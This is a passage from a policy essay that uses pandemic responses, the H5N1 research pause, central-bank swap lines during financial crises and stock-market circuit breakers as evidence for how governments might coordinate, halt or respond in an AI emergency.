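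The text accompanying WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines an event broadly, including "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A government may therefore have to report a danger before anyone falls ill. The American AI laws do not similarly require a company to report that its model has just learned to break into hospital computer systems if no one has yet been harmed.

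The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It asks the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to reply. The WHO generally may not share what a government has told it until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or has evidence that control measures are likely to fail.

The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected country and an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee can meet by video call or confer electronically, according to the WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2023). The affected country can put its case but has no veto, and if it still disagrees after 48 hours, the procedure goes ahead.

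After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless renewed. The WHO can't fine a government or close a border. It centrally issues warnings and decides how serious the danger is, while some two hundred governments separately decide what to do.

### Four outbreaks on the same clock

The table counts days from the day the WHO first heard of each outbreak, because the date of the first infection is usually uncertain.

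| Outbreak | WHO first hears | Warning to all governments | Emergency declaration | Large-scale action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 10 February 2003 | Day 30 | No such procedure yet | Hong Kong and Singapore around day 45, China on day 69 |
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | Day 12 | Day 13 | Mexico closes schools from day 12; vaccination starts after about five months |
| Ebola | Mid-March 2014 | About day 9 | About day 147 | UN emergency mission around day 189 |
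| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | Day 5 | Day 30 | Most governments around day 70 |

#### SARS

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The International Health Regulations then in force covered only cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), so China had no duty under them to report SARS. The WHO learned of a strange illness in Guangdong province from an email. Eleven days later, an infected doctor checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

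The WHO, then led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, issued a global alert on 12 March. In April it advised travellers to postpone trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later to Beijing and Toronto. No rule gave it the power to do this, and Canada protested. China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing on 20 April and began isolating patients on a large scale. On 5 July the WHO announced that every known chain of transmission had ended. About 8,100 people had fallen ill and 774 had died.

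The end of the SARS outbreak is weaker evidence for the Leviathan argument than it may seem. The WHO, a central body, went beyond its written powers, but it could not enforce its advice. It relied on publicity, and on travellers and airlines taking the advice seriously. The biology also helped a great deal. SARS patients mostly infect others after they are visibly ill, so isolating the sick was enough to stop the outbreak. China's main effort began on day 69, about as late as most governments' response to COVID-19, but SARS was still containable.

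SARS prompted the WHO's members to quickly finish a decade of negotiations over new Regulations, which they adopted in 2005. The new rules extended the duty to report to almost any threat and gave the WHO more formal authority than it had in 2003. They also left it less freedom to improvise, because the Director-General now had to meet set conditions before acting.

#### H1N1

H1N1 was the new system's first serious test, and the warning came quickly. Mexico reported an outbreak of respiratory illness on 12 April 2009. On 18 April the United States reported that two children in California had a new influenza virus, and a week later the WHO declared an emergency.

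Many people later decided that the WHO had overreacted to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. Laboratories confirmed only about 18,500 deaths, and European parliamentarians accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat. Later estimates put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands. Vaccination began in the autumn, when the second wave was already under way in much of the northern hemisphere.

#### Ebola

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea killed more than 11,000 people. The WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity with staff in the affected villages, called it unprecedented by the end of the month and out of control in June, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. Some WHO officials had worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies, and the criticism over H1N1 may have made them more cautious.

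Scattered observers recognised the danger of the 2014 Ebola outbreak months before the WHO acted. Their warnings achieved little in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had few doctors and no way to isolate thousands of patients. Nigeria did better, although it had never had an Ebola case. When a sick traveller landed in Lagos in July, before the WHO declared an emergency, officials used an emergency centre they had built for polio and a procedure they already practised. They traced nearly 900 contacts and ended the country's outbreak after 20 cases.

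### COVID-19: late warnings and ignored ones

The best account of the early weeks of COVID-19 comes from an expert group that the WHO commissioned. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19* (2021), and its companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), give the main dates:

- 24 December 2019: Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory.
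- 30 December: City officials send hospitals two urgent notices.
- 31 December: A news outlet reports on one of the notices, and the WHO hears the same day.
- 5 January 2020: The WHO alerts all governments.
- 11 January: The virus's genome becomes public.
- 13 January: Thailand confirms the first case outside China.
- 20 January: Chinese experts confirm on television that people are infecting one another.
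- 22–23 January: The Emergency Committee splits over whether to recommend a declaration. China locks down Wuhan.
- 30 January: The Director-General declares an emergency. Countries outside China have reported 98 cases.
- 11 March: The Director-General calls the outbreak a pandemic. The worldwide count is now 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

Detection worked well. The WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on one day: an email from Taiwan's health authorities, an alert on a website that collects outbreak reports, and its own office in China, which had noticed a public bulletin. Any one of these would have raised the alarm, as the earlier arithmetic about independent evaluators would suggest.

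The warning that followed was incomplete. According to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, an expert whom Beijing had sent to Wuhan announced on 11 January that the spread was under control, and the city's health commission reported no evidence that the virus spread between people. The WHO warned that it might, but kept reporting that there was no definitive evidence. The Panel thinks the WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people, since respiratory viruses usually do. China took 20 days from the first alarm to confirm that it was.

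The WHO then lost eight more days between the committee's two meetings. The Panel judged that the outbreak probably already met the criteria for a declaration on 22 January. In the United States, the epidemic was doubling every 2.68 days by early March, and at that rate an eight-day delay multiplies infections by $2^{8/2.68}$, or about eight. But an earlier declaration would have helped only in countries that acted on it, and few acted on the actual one.

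The declaration of 30 January was the WHO's highest level of alarm, and the committee added that countries could still interrupt the spread if they tested, isolated patients and traced contacts. Most governments waited until March, when their own hospitals were filling up. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It said governments had not appreciated the threat or known how to respond, and that waiting had seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while the danger was uncertain.

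This failure differed from the one Hobbes described. A government that tested and isolated patients in February would have protected its own people even if its neighbours did nothing, so it had no need to trust them first. These governments had the authority to act at home and had been warned, but they misjudged the danger. For AI, this counts against any arrangement in which officials must be persuaded of a danger that nobody in their country has yet experienced.

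Some countries did act early on the same information. Thailand activated its emergency centre by 4 January, Viet Nam's deputy prime minister ordered an action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a task force of several ministries on 22 January, a day before it confirmed its first case. Most of the early responders had been through SARS or a related outbreak. Formal measures of readiness were a much poorer guide. The Panel found that countries' scores on several preparedness assessments didn't predict how well they coped, and the United States had ranked highest on one of them. The Panel also found that responses worked best where it was clear who made decisions, but it reviewed only 28 chosen countries, and cross-country statistics can test that claim better.

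Chinese officials played down the danger for weeks, then closed a city of 11 million people. A joint mission with the WHO credited the lockdown and related measures with rapidly reducing transmission. Strong central government helped China act quickly but slowed its warning, because local officials and doctors had reason to fear the people above them.

#### If the WHO could have given orders

If the WHO's advice of 30 January 2020 had been enforceable, it might have saved a great many lives, since it included testing, isolation and contact tracing. The same advice recommended no travel restrictions, but *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023) reports that virtually all countries used international travel measures anyway. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 174 countries, territories and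 areas had restrictions by 23 March.

Scholars disagree about whether these travel restrictions broke the International Health Regulations. Some restrictions came too late to help, but early ones probably gave places such as Taiwan and New Zealand more time. If the WHO had held sovereign power over governments, it could have forced all of them to test in February, but it could also have forced the early movers to keep their borders open. Because governments decided separately, there was far too little testing worldwide, but they could still discover that part of the WHO's advice was questionable.

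No strong world authority has existed, so these outbreaks can show how a weak one fails, but not whether a strong one would have done better.

### What scattered scientists did quickly

While governments hesitated, researchers acted quickly, sometimes without permission. A team in Shanghai led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen had sequenced the complete genome of SARS-CoV-2 by 5 January 2020. Chinese officials had told laboratories not to publish such results without approval. On 11 January Zhang let an Australian colleague post the sequence online, and the next day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

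Two days after the genome sequence appeared, the WHO published a testing protocol from its partner laboratories, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design. By 20 January the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit founded in 2017 after the Ebola epidemic, was sponsoring vaccine projects. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March. In April, public health experts considered 12 to 18 months optimistic for a vaccine. According to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021), the WHO gave the first vaccine emergency approval on 31 December 2020. That was 355 days after the sequence came out.

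The development of COVID-19 vaccines is the best historical case for a decentralized defensive response. Many teams could try at once and only a few had to succeed, which made it what Hirshleifer called a best-shot problem. But governments paid for much of the work. One US agency had invested $14 billion in vaccines, treatments and tests by November 2020. Distribution went much worse than development because it required governments to share. By April 2020, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies, and rich countries later bought most of the early vaccine doses.

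### The H5N1 research pause

One episode in the history of infectious disease resembles a general halt. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. A US advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

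On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to explain the work and let governments review the safety rules. No authority ordered the pause, and the signatories faced no penalty for breaking it.

The pause lasted just over a year. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured extending it, and the journals had published both papers in full by June. On 23 January 2013 the researchers announced that work would resume in countries that had settled their safety rules. Scientists in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, had to wait for the US government to finish its rules.

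Nobody is known to have broken the pause, contrary to what Hobbes's account of promises would suggest. But conditions were unusually favorable, because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and many depended on the same public funders, who could punish violators without a formal agreement. The laboratories lost publications by waiting a year, whereas an AI developer could lose its market.

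The pause also began about four months after Fouchier had described his results at a conference, which would be far too late in a two-week emergency. The researchers who wanted to resume the work decided when to resume it. The US government later halted new funding for certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses from October 2014 to December 2017. This halt lasted three times as long as the researchers' pause, but it did not bind laboratories with other funding.

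### The rules in 2026

Since COVID-19, governments have improved how they raise the alarm more than how they respond to it. The amended Regulations came into force in September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 countries. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General can declare when a disease is at high risk of spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, even if this has not yet happened. The new level addresses a problem from early 2020, when many governments did not realise that the January declaration was already the highest alarm.

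The amendments also change the rule for when a country refuses the WHO's help in assessing an outbreak. Previously the WHO could choose whether to share what it knew with other states, but now it "should" do so if the risk is big enough. The WHO's recommendations are still non-binding, so a government could ignore the higher alarm as easily as the old one.

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. It is legally binding on countries that join, but none can join until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make from them.

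The annex tries to solve the problem that a country reporting an outbreak helps everyone else but often suffers for it. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments began banning flights from southern Africa within days. Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples with the WHO around the start of 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* says that timely reporting depends on a state's ability to detect an outbreak and its willingness to tell others. A 24-hour deadline does little to make states more willing to report.

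Governments missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the annex. In September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the Agreement's architects had warned about further delay. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) described delegations as still working out which pathogens the system should cover and what role laboratories and databases should have. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress after two weeks of talks in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect,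 which would be more than seven years after the outbreak that prompted it.

The United States will not be among them for now. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The government also rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025. The WHO had few powers over the United States, so the withdrawal suggests that keeping an international body weak does not guarantee that a great power will stay in it.

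### Viruses and models

Chatham House treats COVID-19 as the failure that AI governance must avoid repeating. Its researchers argue that a crisis is least likely to produce good international rules when people dispute its origin, distrust the experts and can blame someone in particular. An AI emergency could easily have all three features, as the June dispute over Anthropic's models suggests. However, Chatham House focuses mainly on what governments build after a crisis, and less on how they get through the first two weeks.

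For that fortnight, the most important difference is who can find the danger. A virus makes people ill in places its discoverer doesn't control, so doctors in Wuhan, officials in Taiwan and volunteers reading the news could all notice the outbreak without Beijing's permission. A model on its developer's own computers doesn't make anyone ill, so outsiders usually have no equivalent of the WHO's three routes. Detection by outsiders is the health system's greatest strength, and it would be the hardest part to copy in AI governance.

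Once someone uses the model in an attack, or its developer publishes the weights, many people can detect the danger. By then it can spread faster than a disease. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in one day and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals hadn't installed it. A software fix can take days to develop, while a vaccine took 355 days, but somebody still has to deliver either one to everyone who needs it.

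An early stop is much easier for AI than it was for the coronavirus, because a company that still controls its model can switch it off. Its position is more like that of the bird flu researchers, who had the dangerous virus in their own freezers.

A general halt would also involve far fewer people than a pandemic response, which depended on nearly every government and on billions of people changing how they lived. But the parties to a halt would be giving up something they want, whereas no government wanted the coronavirus.

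## Historical evidence: financial crises

The 2008 financial crisis was another emergency in which a few institutions mattered most. A central bank issues a country's money and lends to its commercial banks when nobody else will. No central bank can give orders to another, but about six weeks after the worst weekend of the crisis, fourteen of them could get emergency dollars from the US Federal Reserve (the Fed). In the same weeks, national authorities failed to agree on the rescue of one bank and split another along national borders.

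### How a swap line works

In the summer of 2007, losses on American mortgages made banks wary of lending to one another. Many European banks had bought American mortgage securities with short-term dollar loans, which they had to keep renewing. The European Central Bank (ECB) could create unlimited euros but no dollars. The euro area held about $200 billion in foreign currency reserves, and the ECB eventually borrowed more than $310 billion from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), according to Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018), in *The Federal Reserve’s Swap Lines*. All three were senior officials at the Fed or the US Treasury during the crisis, so they know the decisions well and have some reason to defend them.

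A swap line lets a foreign central bank borrow dollars from the Fed in exchange for its own currency. Suppose that a euro costs $1.25 and a French bank needs $125 million for a week:

1. The ECB credits the Fed with €100 million, and the Fed credits the ECB with $125 million.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to the French bank and decides what collateral to accept.
3. A week later, the French bank repays the dollars with interest.
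4. The ECB returns the $125 million to the Fed, plus about $24,300 in interest at a yearly rate of 1%, and gets its €100 million back.

If the euro falls to $1.20 during that week, the €100 million is worth only $120 million, but the ECB still owes $125 million because the two banks fixed the exchange rate at the start. If the French bank fails, the ECB takes the loss. The Fed loses money only if the ECB doesn't pay. Real loans are much larger. On 18 March 2020 the ECB borrowed $36.3 billion for seven days at 0.45%, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?* The interest on that loan comes to about $3.2 million.

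The arrangement divides the work sensibly. Only the Fed can create dollars, but it knows little about a bank in Lyon, so the ECB decides which banks get them. The Fed keeps some control because it can refuse any individual loan.

### From December 2007 to April 2009

On 15 September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and lending between banks nearly stopped. The table counts days from the filing.

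| Date | Days after Lehman | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | Nine months before | The Fed announces swap lines for the ECB ($20 billion) and Switzerland ($4 billion) |
| 18 September 2008 | 3 | The Fed adds Britain, Canada and Japan |
| 24 September | 9 | The Fed adds Australia, Denmark, Norway and Sweden |
| 29 September | 14 | The Fed raises the combined limit to $620 billion |
| 8 October | 23 | Six central banks cut interest rates together |
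| 13–14 October | 28 | The Fed removes the limits for the ECB, Britain, Japan and Switzerland |
| 28–29 October | 43 | The Fed adds New Zealand, then Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea |
| 14–15 November | 60 | G20 leaders meet in Washington |
| Mid-December | About 90 | Outstanding loans peak at more than $580 billion |
| 2 April 2009 | 199 | G20 leaders meet in London |

Dollars became scarce in August 2007, but the Fed took about four months to set up the first swap lines. Officials on both sides hesitated. Some at the Fed thought foreign central banks should use their own reserves, or worried that a dramatic measure would frighten the markets. In September 2008, the Fed needed three days to extend the lines to three more countries. By then the contracts existed and both sides knew how to use them.

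The Fed had also shortened its own decision process. The day after Lehman failed, its policy committee let a small subcommittee agree new swap lines with the main central banks without another vote of the full committee, according to Steil's *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker*. The three new lines followed two days later. This was close to a pre-agreed trigger, but the subcommittee still had to judge each case.

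The joint interest rate cut of 8 October attracted much more attention. The Fed, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada and Sweden each cut their main rate by half a percentage point. The Swiss central bank also cut its rate, and the Bank of Japan publicly supported the move. But a slightly cheaper loan doesn't help a bank that nobody trusts to repay it. The cuts calmed markets only modestly at best, according to *Bankers' Trust*, a book on personal relations between central bankers.

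The G20, a group of the largest economies, acted too late to help in the worst weeks of the crisis. By the time its leaders met in November 2008, the Fed had already removed the limits on its main swap lines, which supply dollars to other central banks. The leaders helped more with the recovery, agreeing in London to triple the resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, to $750 billion.

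The G20 countries also promised not to raise trade barriers. Within months, 17 of the 20 had broken that pledge with a combined 47 measures, according to *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (Drezner, 2012), which seems to justify Hobbes's doubts about promises. But protectionist measures affected less than 0.8% of world trade in the first year after the peak of the crisis, so the arrangement survived. Unlike a general halt, a trade agreement can survive many small violations.

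### Lehman, Fortis and the limits of cooperation

On Friday 12 September 2008, American officials summoned the heads of the big Wall Street banks to the New York Fed to find a buyer for Lehman before markets opened on Monday. By Sunday the only potential buyer left was Barclays, a British bank. Other Wall Street banks were prepared to finance the bad assets that Barclays didn't want. But Barclays also had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale was complete, because otherwise Lehman's trading partners would have left at once.

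British listing rules required a shareholder vote on a guarantee like that, which would have taken weeks. The British regulator, the Financial Services Authority, declined to waive the rule, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

The British regulator had good reasons not to waive the shareholder vote on Barclays' guarantee of Lehman. The guarantee would have made a British bank, and perhaps British taxpayers, responsible for an American firm whose losses nobody knew, and the American government wasn't offering to share the risk. An authority over both countries could have waived the vote that weekend, but that might have moved Lehman's losses to Britain and endangered Barclays.

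The lack of a higher authority wasn't the only obstacle to saving Lehman. The Fed said it couldn't legally lend to Lehman because Lehman had too little collateral. The economist Laurence Ball has since argued that Lehman had enough and that the Fed could have saved it. Two days after letting Lehman fail, the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG without asking anyone abroad. If Ball is right, a single national authority had the power to prevent the failure and chose not to use it.

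Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank with a large business in Luxembourg, was a clearer test of joint action. On 28 September the three governments agreed to invest €11.2 billion in it, each in the part of the bank in its own country, but customers and other banks kept withdrawing money. On 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, and two days later Belgium agreed to sell most of the rest to the French bank BNP Paribas.

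The joint rescue lasted five days. In June of that year, EU finance ministries, central banks and regulators had signed a memorandum on cooperating in this kind of crisis, but it wasn't legally binding and left open who would pay. Fortis's depositors lost nothing. Shareholders sued over the sale, however, and the dispute brought down the Belgian government in December.

Other governments acted quickly at their neighbours' expense. On 30 September Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts without consulting the rest of Europe. British banks complained that savers were moving money to Irish ones, and within two weeks most European governments had offered their own guarantees. On 8 October, the day of the joint rate cut, Britain used a 2001 anti-terrorism law to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank.

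National authorities cooperated well when one of them could supply what the others lacked and gained from doing so, but badly when they had to divide a loss. In Hirshleifer's terms, lending dollars was a best-shot problem, since the Federal Reserve's willingness was enough. The Fortis rescue was a weakest-link problem, because it ended when one of the three governments preferred to look after its own part.

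### March 2020

The swap lines had their next big test in the pandemic. After the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020, investors worldwide tried to get dollars, and trading in the currency nearly stopped, as Wells (2024) recounts in *The Fed's Dollar Liquidity Swap Lines*. On Sunday 15 March the Fed lowered the price of its permanent lines with five foreign central banks and offered loans of up to 84 days. On 19 March it again opened temporary lines for the nine other countries that had received them in 2008.

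The Fed could reuse its old contracts and list of partners, so the network reached its full size eight days after the WHO's announcement, compared with six weeks after Lehman's failure. Lending peaked in May at about $470 billion, according to Brookings. Many of the same countries' health ministries had spent February deciding whether the virus was dangerous. The comparison somewhat favors the central banks, since a dollar shortage shows up in market prices within minutes and a central bank can end it by crediting an account.

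### Credit Suisse

In March 2023 the Swiss authorities rescued Credit Suisse, one of the world's thirty or so most important banks. On 15 March its shares fell by up to 30% after its largest shareholder ruled out investing more. That night the Swiss central bank offered it a loan. By the evening of Sunday 19 March, the government had arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs. To support the sale, the central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses.

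This time the Swiss government issued an emergency ordinance that let the merger proceed without a shareholder vote. Both banks were Swiss, so one government had all the power it needed and could use it in four days. The case supports the Leviathan argument within a single country. The international response again relied on swap lines. That same evening, the Fed and five other central banks announced that they would offer dollars daily instead of weekly.

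The rescue gives less reason for confidence in plans made in advance. After 2008, governments required the biggest banks and their regulators to prepare for a failure. Swiss officials had a plan for Credit Suisse that would have made its creditors bear the losses, and they had discussed it with American and British regulators. They dropped it on the weekend of the rescue because they feared that using it in nervous markets would spread the panic. They may have been right, but an AI developer or government could likewise drop its plan to halt when the plan was needed.

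The Swiss regulator also wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, which may have been unlawful. In October 2025, two and a half years later and long after the merger was complete, a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had no legal basis for doing so. The regulator appealed.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use a stricter kind of advance plan. A market-wide circuit breaker stops all share trading once prices have fallen by a fixed amount, and nobody has to decide anything on the day. American exchanges introduced one after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. The present version measures the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, from the previous day's close:

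| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% halt took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, but it didn't end the fall in prices. On 16 March the index closed 12% down, and it kept falling until 23 March. The halts are meant only to give investors a few minutes to find out what is happening and to let buyers come forward. Economists can't easily tell how much they helped, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

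China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first trading day. On 7 January, prices fell 5% within about 15 minutes, and trading ended for the day almost as soon as it resumed after the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

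The thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, investors knew that another small drop would lock them in until the next day, so they hurried to sell, which caused the drop. Economists call this a magnet effect. The regulator said the rule hadn't been the main cause of the fall in prices but had done more harm than good.

A pre-agreed trigger for AI could have the same effect. If all developers had to stop training once any model passed a certain test, a company that heard a rival was close to passing would have a reason to finish its own training run first, or to publish its model's weights while it still could. The trigger would therefore have to take effect before companies could react to it. This is another reason to start with a mild measure and to set the condition for a general halt far from the condition for that measure.

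American circuit breakers have a threshold that everyone can see and a single regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves the rule for every American exchange. There is no equivalent regulator across borders. After the attacks of September 2001, New York's stock exchange stayed closed until the following Monday while London's and Frankfurt's kept trading.

### What does 2008 prove?

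The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that global economic governance worked after the 2008 financial crisis. In the first nine months, world industrial output fell further than it had over the same period after the 1929 crash, and trade fell more than twice as far. But four years after the crisis began, output was 10% above its starting level, whereas four years after the 1929 crash it was still a third below. Drezner credits American power, existing institutions, and a broad agreement among economists that was missing in the 1930s.

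We can't tell from the recovery alone which of these mattered, but Drezner offers a useful comparison with trade. America's share of world imports fell from 18.1% in 2001 to 12.3% a decade later, and its trade policy was passive, yet the World Trade Organization's rules held up fairly well. This suggests that institutions can sustain some cooperation without a dominant country. But the trade rules mainly restricted what governments could do, whereas a bank short of dollars needed someone to provide them.

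The emergency lending came chiefly from the Fed. At the start of the crisis, the IMF had about $250 billion to lend, less than half of what the Fed lent through its swap lines at the peak. The IMF created a fast new loan for well-run countries in October 2008, but only after it had learned of the Fed's plans, and no country borrowed from it. Sheets and colleagues attribute the lack of borrowers to the loan's conditions, though these were light, and to the stigma of going to the IMF.

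The historian Adam Tooze stresses this dependence on the Fed in his book *Crashed*. He calls its lending "historically unprecedented, spectacular in scale, and almost entirely unheralded", in a passage Quartz quotes. According to an LSE review of the book, a European central banker remarked that "we became the thirteenth district of the Federal Reserve System", which has twelve districts.

Chatham House goes further and describes the immediate response as "highly centralized". It says central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to bypass people who could normally have blocked them. It adds that the crisis hurt all major economies at once, that experts understood how it was spreading, and that the institutions already existed. One drawback, it says, was that poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules that followed but had to live with them.

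These descriptions are more compatible than they seem. The response was centralized inside each country, where one central bank could act without asking anyone. It also centred on the United States, because everybody needed dollars. But no authority stood over all the central banks, and none of them could order another to lend or borrow. The 2008 response therefore refutes the claim that an emergency always needs an authority able to command everyone. It gives less support to the idea that many equal bodies can manage on their own, because the response would probably have failed without the Fed.

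One drawback of relying on a powerful volunteer is that it can refuse. At least seven central banks asked the Fed for a swap line and didn't get one, including those of Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. American banks had far more money at stake in India than in New Zealand, which did get a line. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman at the time, later said that judging other countries' policies had put the Fed in an "uncomfortable" position. Japan's central bank offered dollars to India and Indonesia, which shows an advantage of having more than one possible lender.

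The Fed lends abroad voluntarily, so it could also stop. Foreign officials have begun to ask whether it will still lend to their central banks now that Jerome Powell's term as chair has ended. Asia Times published a proposal for 14 central banks to pool their own dollars in case a future Fed is unwilling to lend. Brookings points out that these banks would have to sell their US government bonds in the middle of a crisis, and that the Fed might have to step in anyway.

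In August 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly pressed the Fed to expand another facility for foreign central banks, which Japan planned to use to support the yen. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) argues that expanding it would give a foreign government short-term control of the Fed's balance sheet. The Fed could move quickly in 2008 partly because politicians didn't decide whom it lent to.

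Nobody planned for the Federal Reserve to act as the world's central bank. *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank* (Wang, 2026) traces how a century of financial crises moved decisions step by step from politicians and international organisations to the Fed. *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (Perry, 2020) argues that even the legal basis for this role is open to dispute. An AI emergency might create a central authority in the same way, without a treaty, if whichever body acted first kept that role afterwards.

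### Is there a Federal Reserve for AI?

In a defensive response, the developer comes closest to the Fed's role, because it would supply something that only it has. If its model can find the flaws in hospital software, the company can let software makers use it to repair them. But the company would also choose whom to help, and a hospital in Nairobi could be refused, as Iceland was. Steil writes that swap lines may also lead banks to take bigger risks with foreign currency because they expect help. Hospitals might likewise put off repairs if they expected an AI company to do the work.

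The closest equivalent to the Fed for a general halt is the US government, but it has no power over Chinese developers. Its interests would also weigh against a halt. The Fed lent abroad because trouble in Europe would soon have reached American banks, whereas an American government that stopped its own companies would give China time to catch up.

In 2008, countries shared losses in a way they might not with AI. Bank failures hurt the United States and Europe at the same time, and China, which owned large amounts of American debt, needed the dollar to stay strong. A cyberattack on widely used software would also hurt many countries at once. But until an attack happens, a new hacking ability is only a possible loss, and it might be an advantage to the government that controls it. The bankers in 2008 could also track the rising cost of borrowing dollars day by day, while officials facing a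 sudden capability jump might have only a company's test results.

Personal trust may be the easiest condition to reproduce. Central bankers met regularly at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and talked frankly at private dinners. Ben Bernanke of the Fed and Mervyn King of the Bank of England had shared an office suite at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. Bernanke, King and Jean-Claude Trichet of the ECB disagreed about what had caused the crisis, but Trichet told the interviewer for *Bankers' Trust* that they had worked as a "collective brain". The book argues that such relationships explain how the first swap lines were set up so fast, and partly explain which central banks got one.

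The argument rests largely on interviews with the bankers themselves, who may overrate how much their friendships mattered. A simpler explanation is that the Fed mostly helped countries where American banks had money at stake. India and New Zealand don't fit that explanation well, so relationships probably mattered in borderline cases.

The staff of the AI safety institutes are starting to get to know one another through the Network, though China's institutions aren't part of it. But the head of an institute can usually promise a counterpart only to pass the message on, whereas Bernanke and Trichet could agree on a plan by telephone and then persuade their own institutions, which had the money and legal power to carry it out. Financial regulators do have powers of their own, and in April 2026 some of them met to discuss the risks from a single AI model.

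## Statistical evidence: central power and emergency outcomes

Either side can find examples in a few famous crises. If the Leviathan argument holds within countries, governments that can gather more power in an emergency should have fewer deaths on average. Posner and Vermeule's defence of a largely unconstrained executive assumes that abuse of power does less harm than delay. Researchers can test both claims because about nine in ten national constitutions have emergency rules, and these rules differ a great deal.

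### Emergency powers and natural disasters

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) asked in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* whether constitutional emergency rules save lives. They had scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six points. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency, including who has to approve it. The other three concern the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

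The data cover up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, and only years in which disasters affected at least one in every thousand inhabitants. In simplified form, the equation is

$$\ln(\text{killed}) = \alpha + \beta \ln(\text{affected}) + \gamma\,(\text{powers}) + \text{controls}$$

The $\beta$ term controls for the size of the disaster. The estimated $\gamma$ was positive, though it should be negative if emergency powers save lives. When disasters affected the same number of people, more of them died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this difference.

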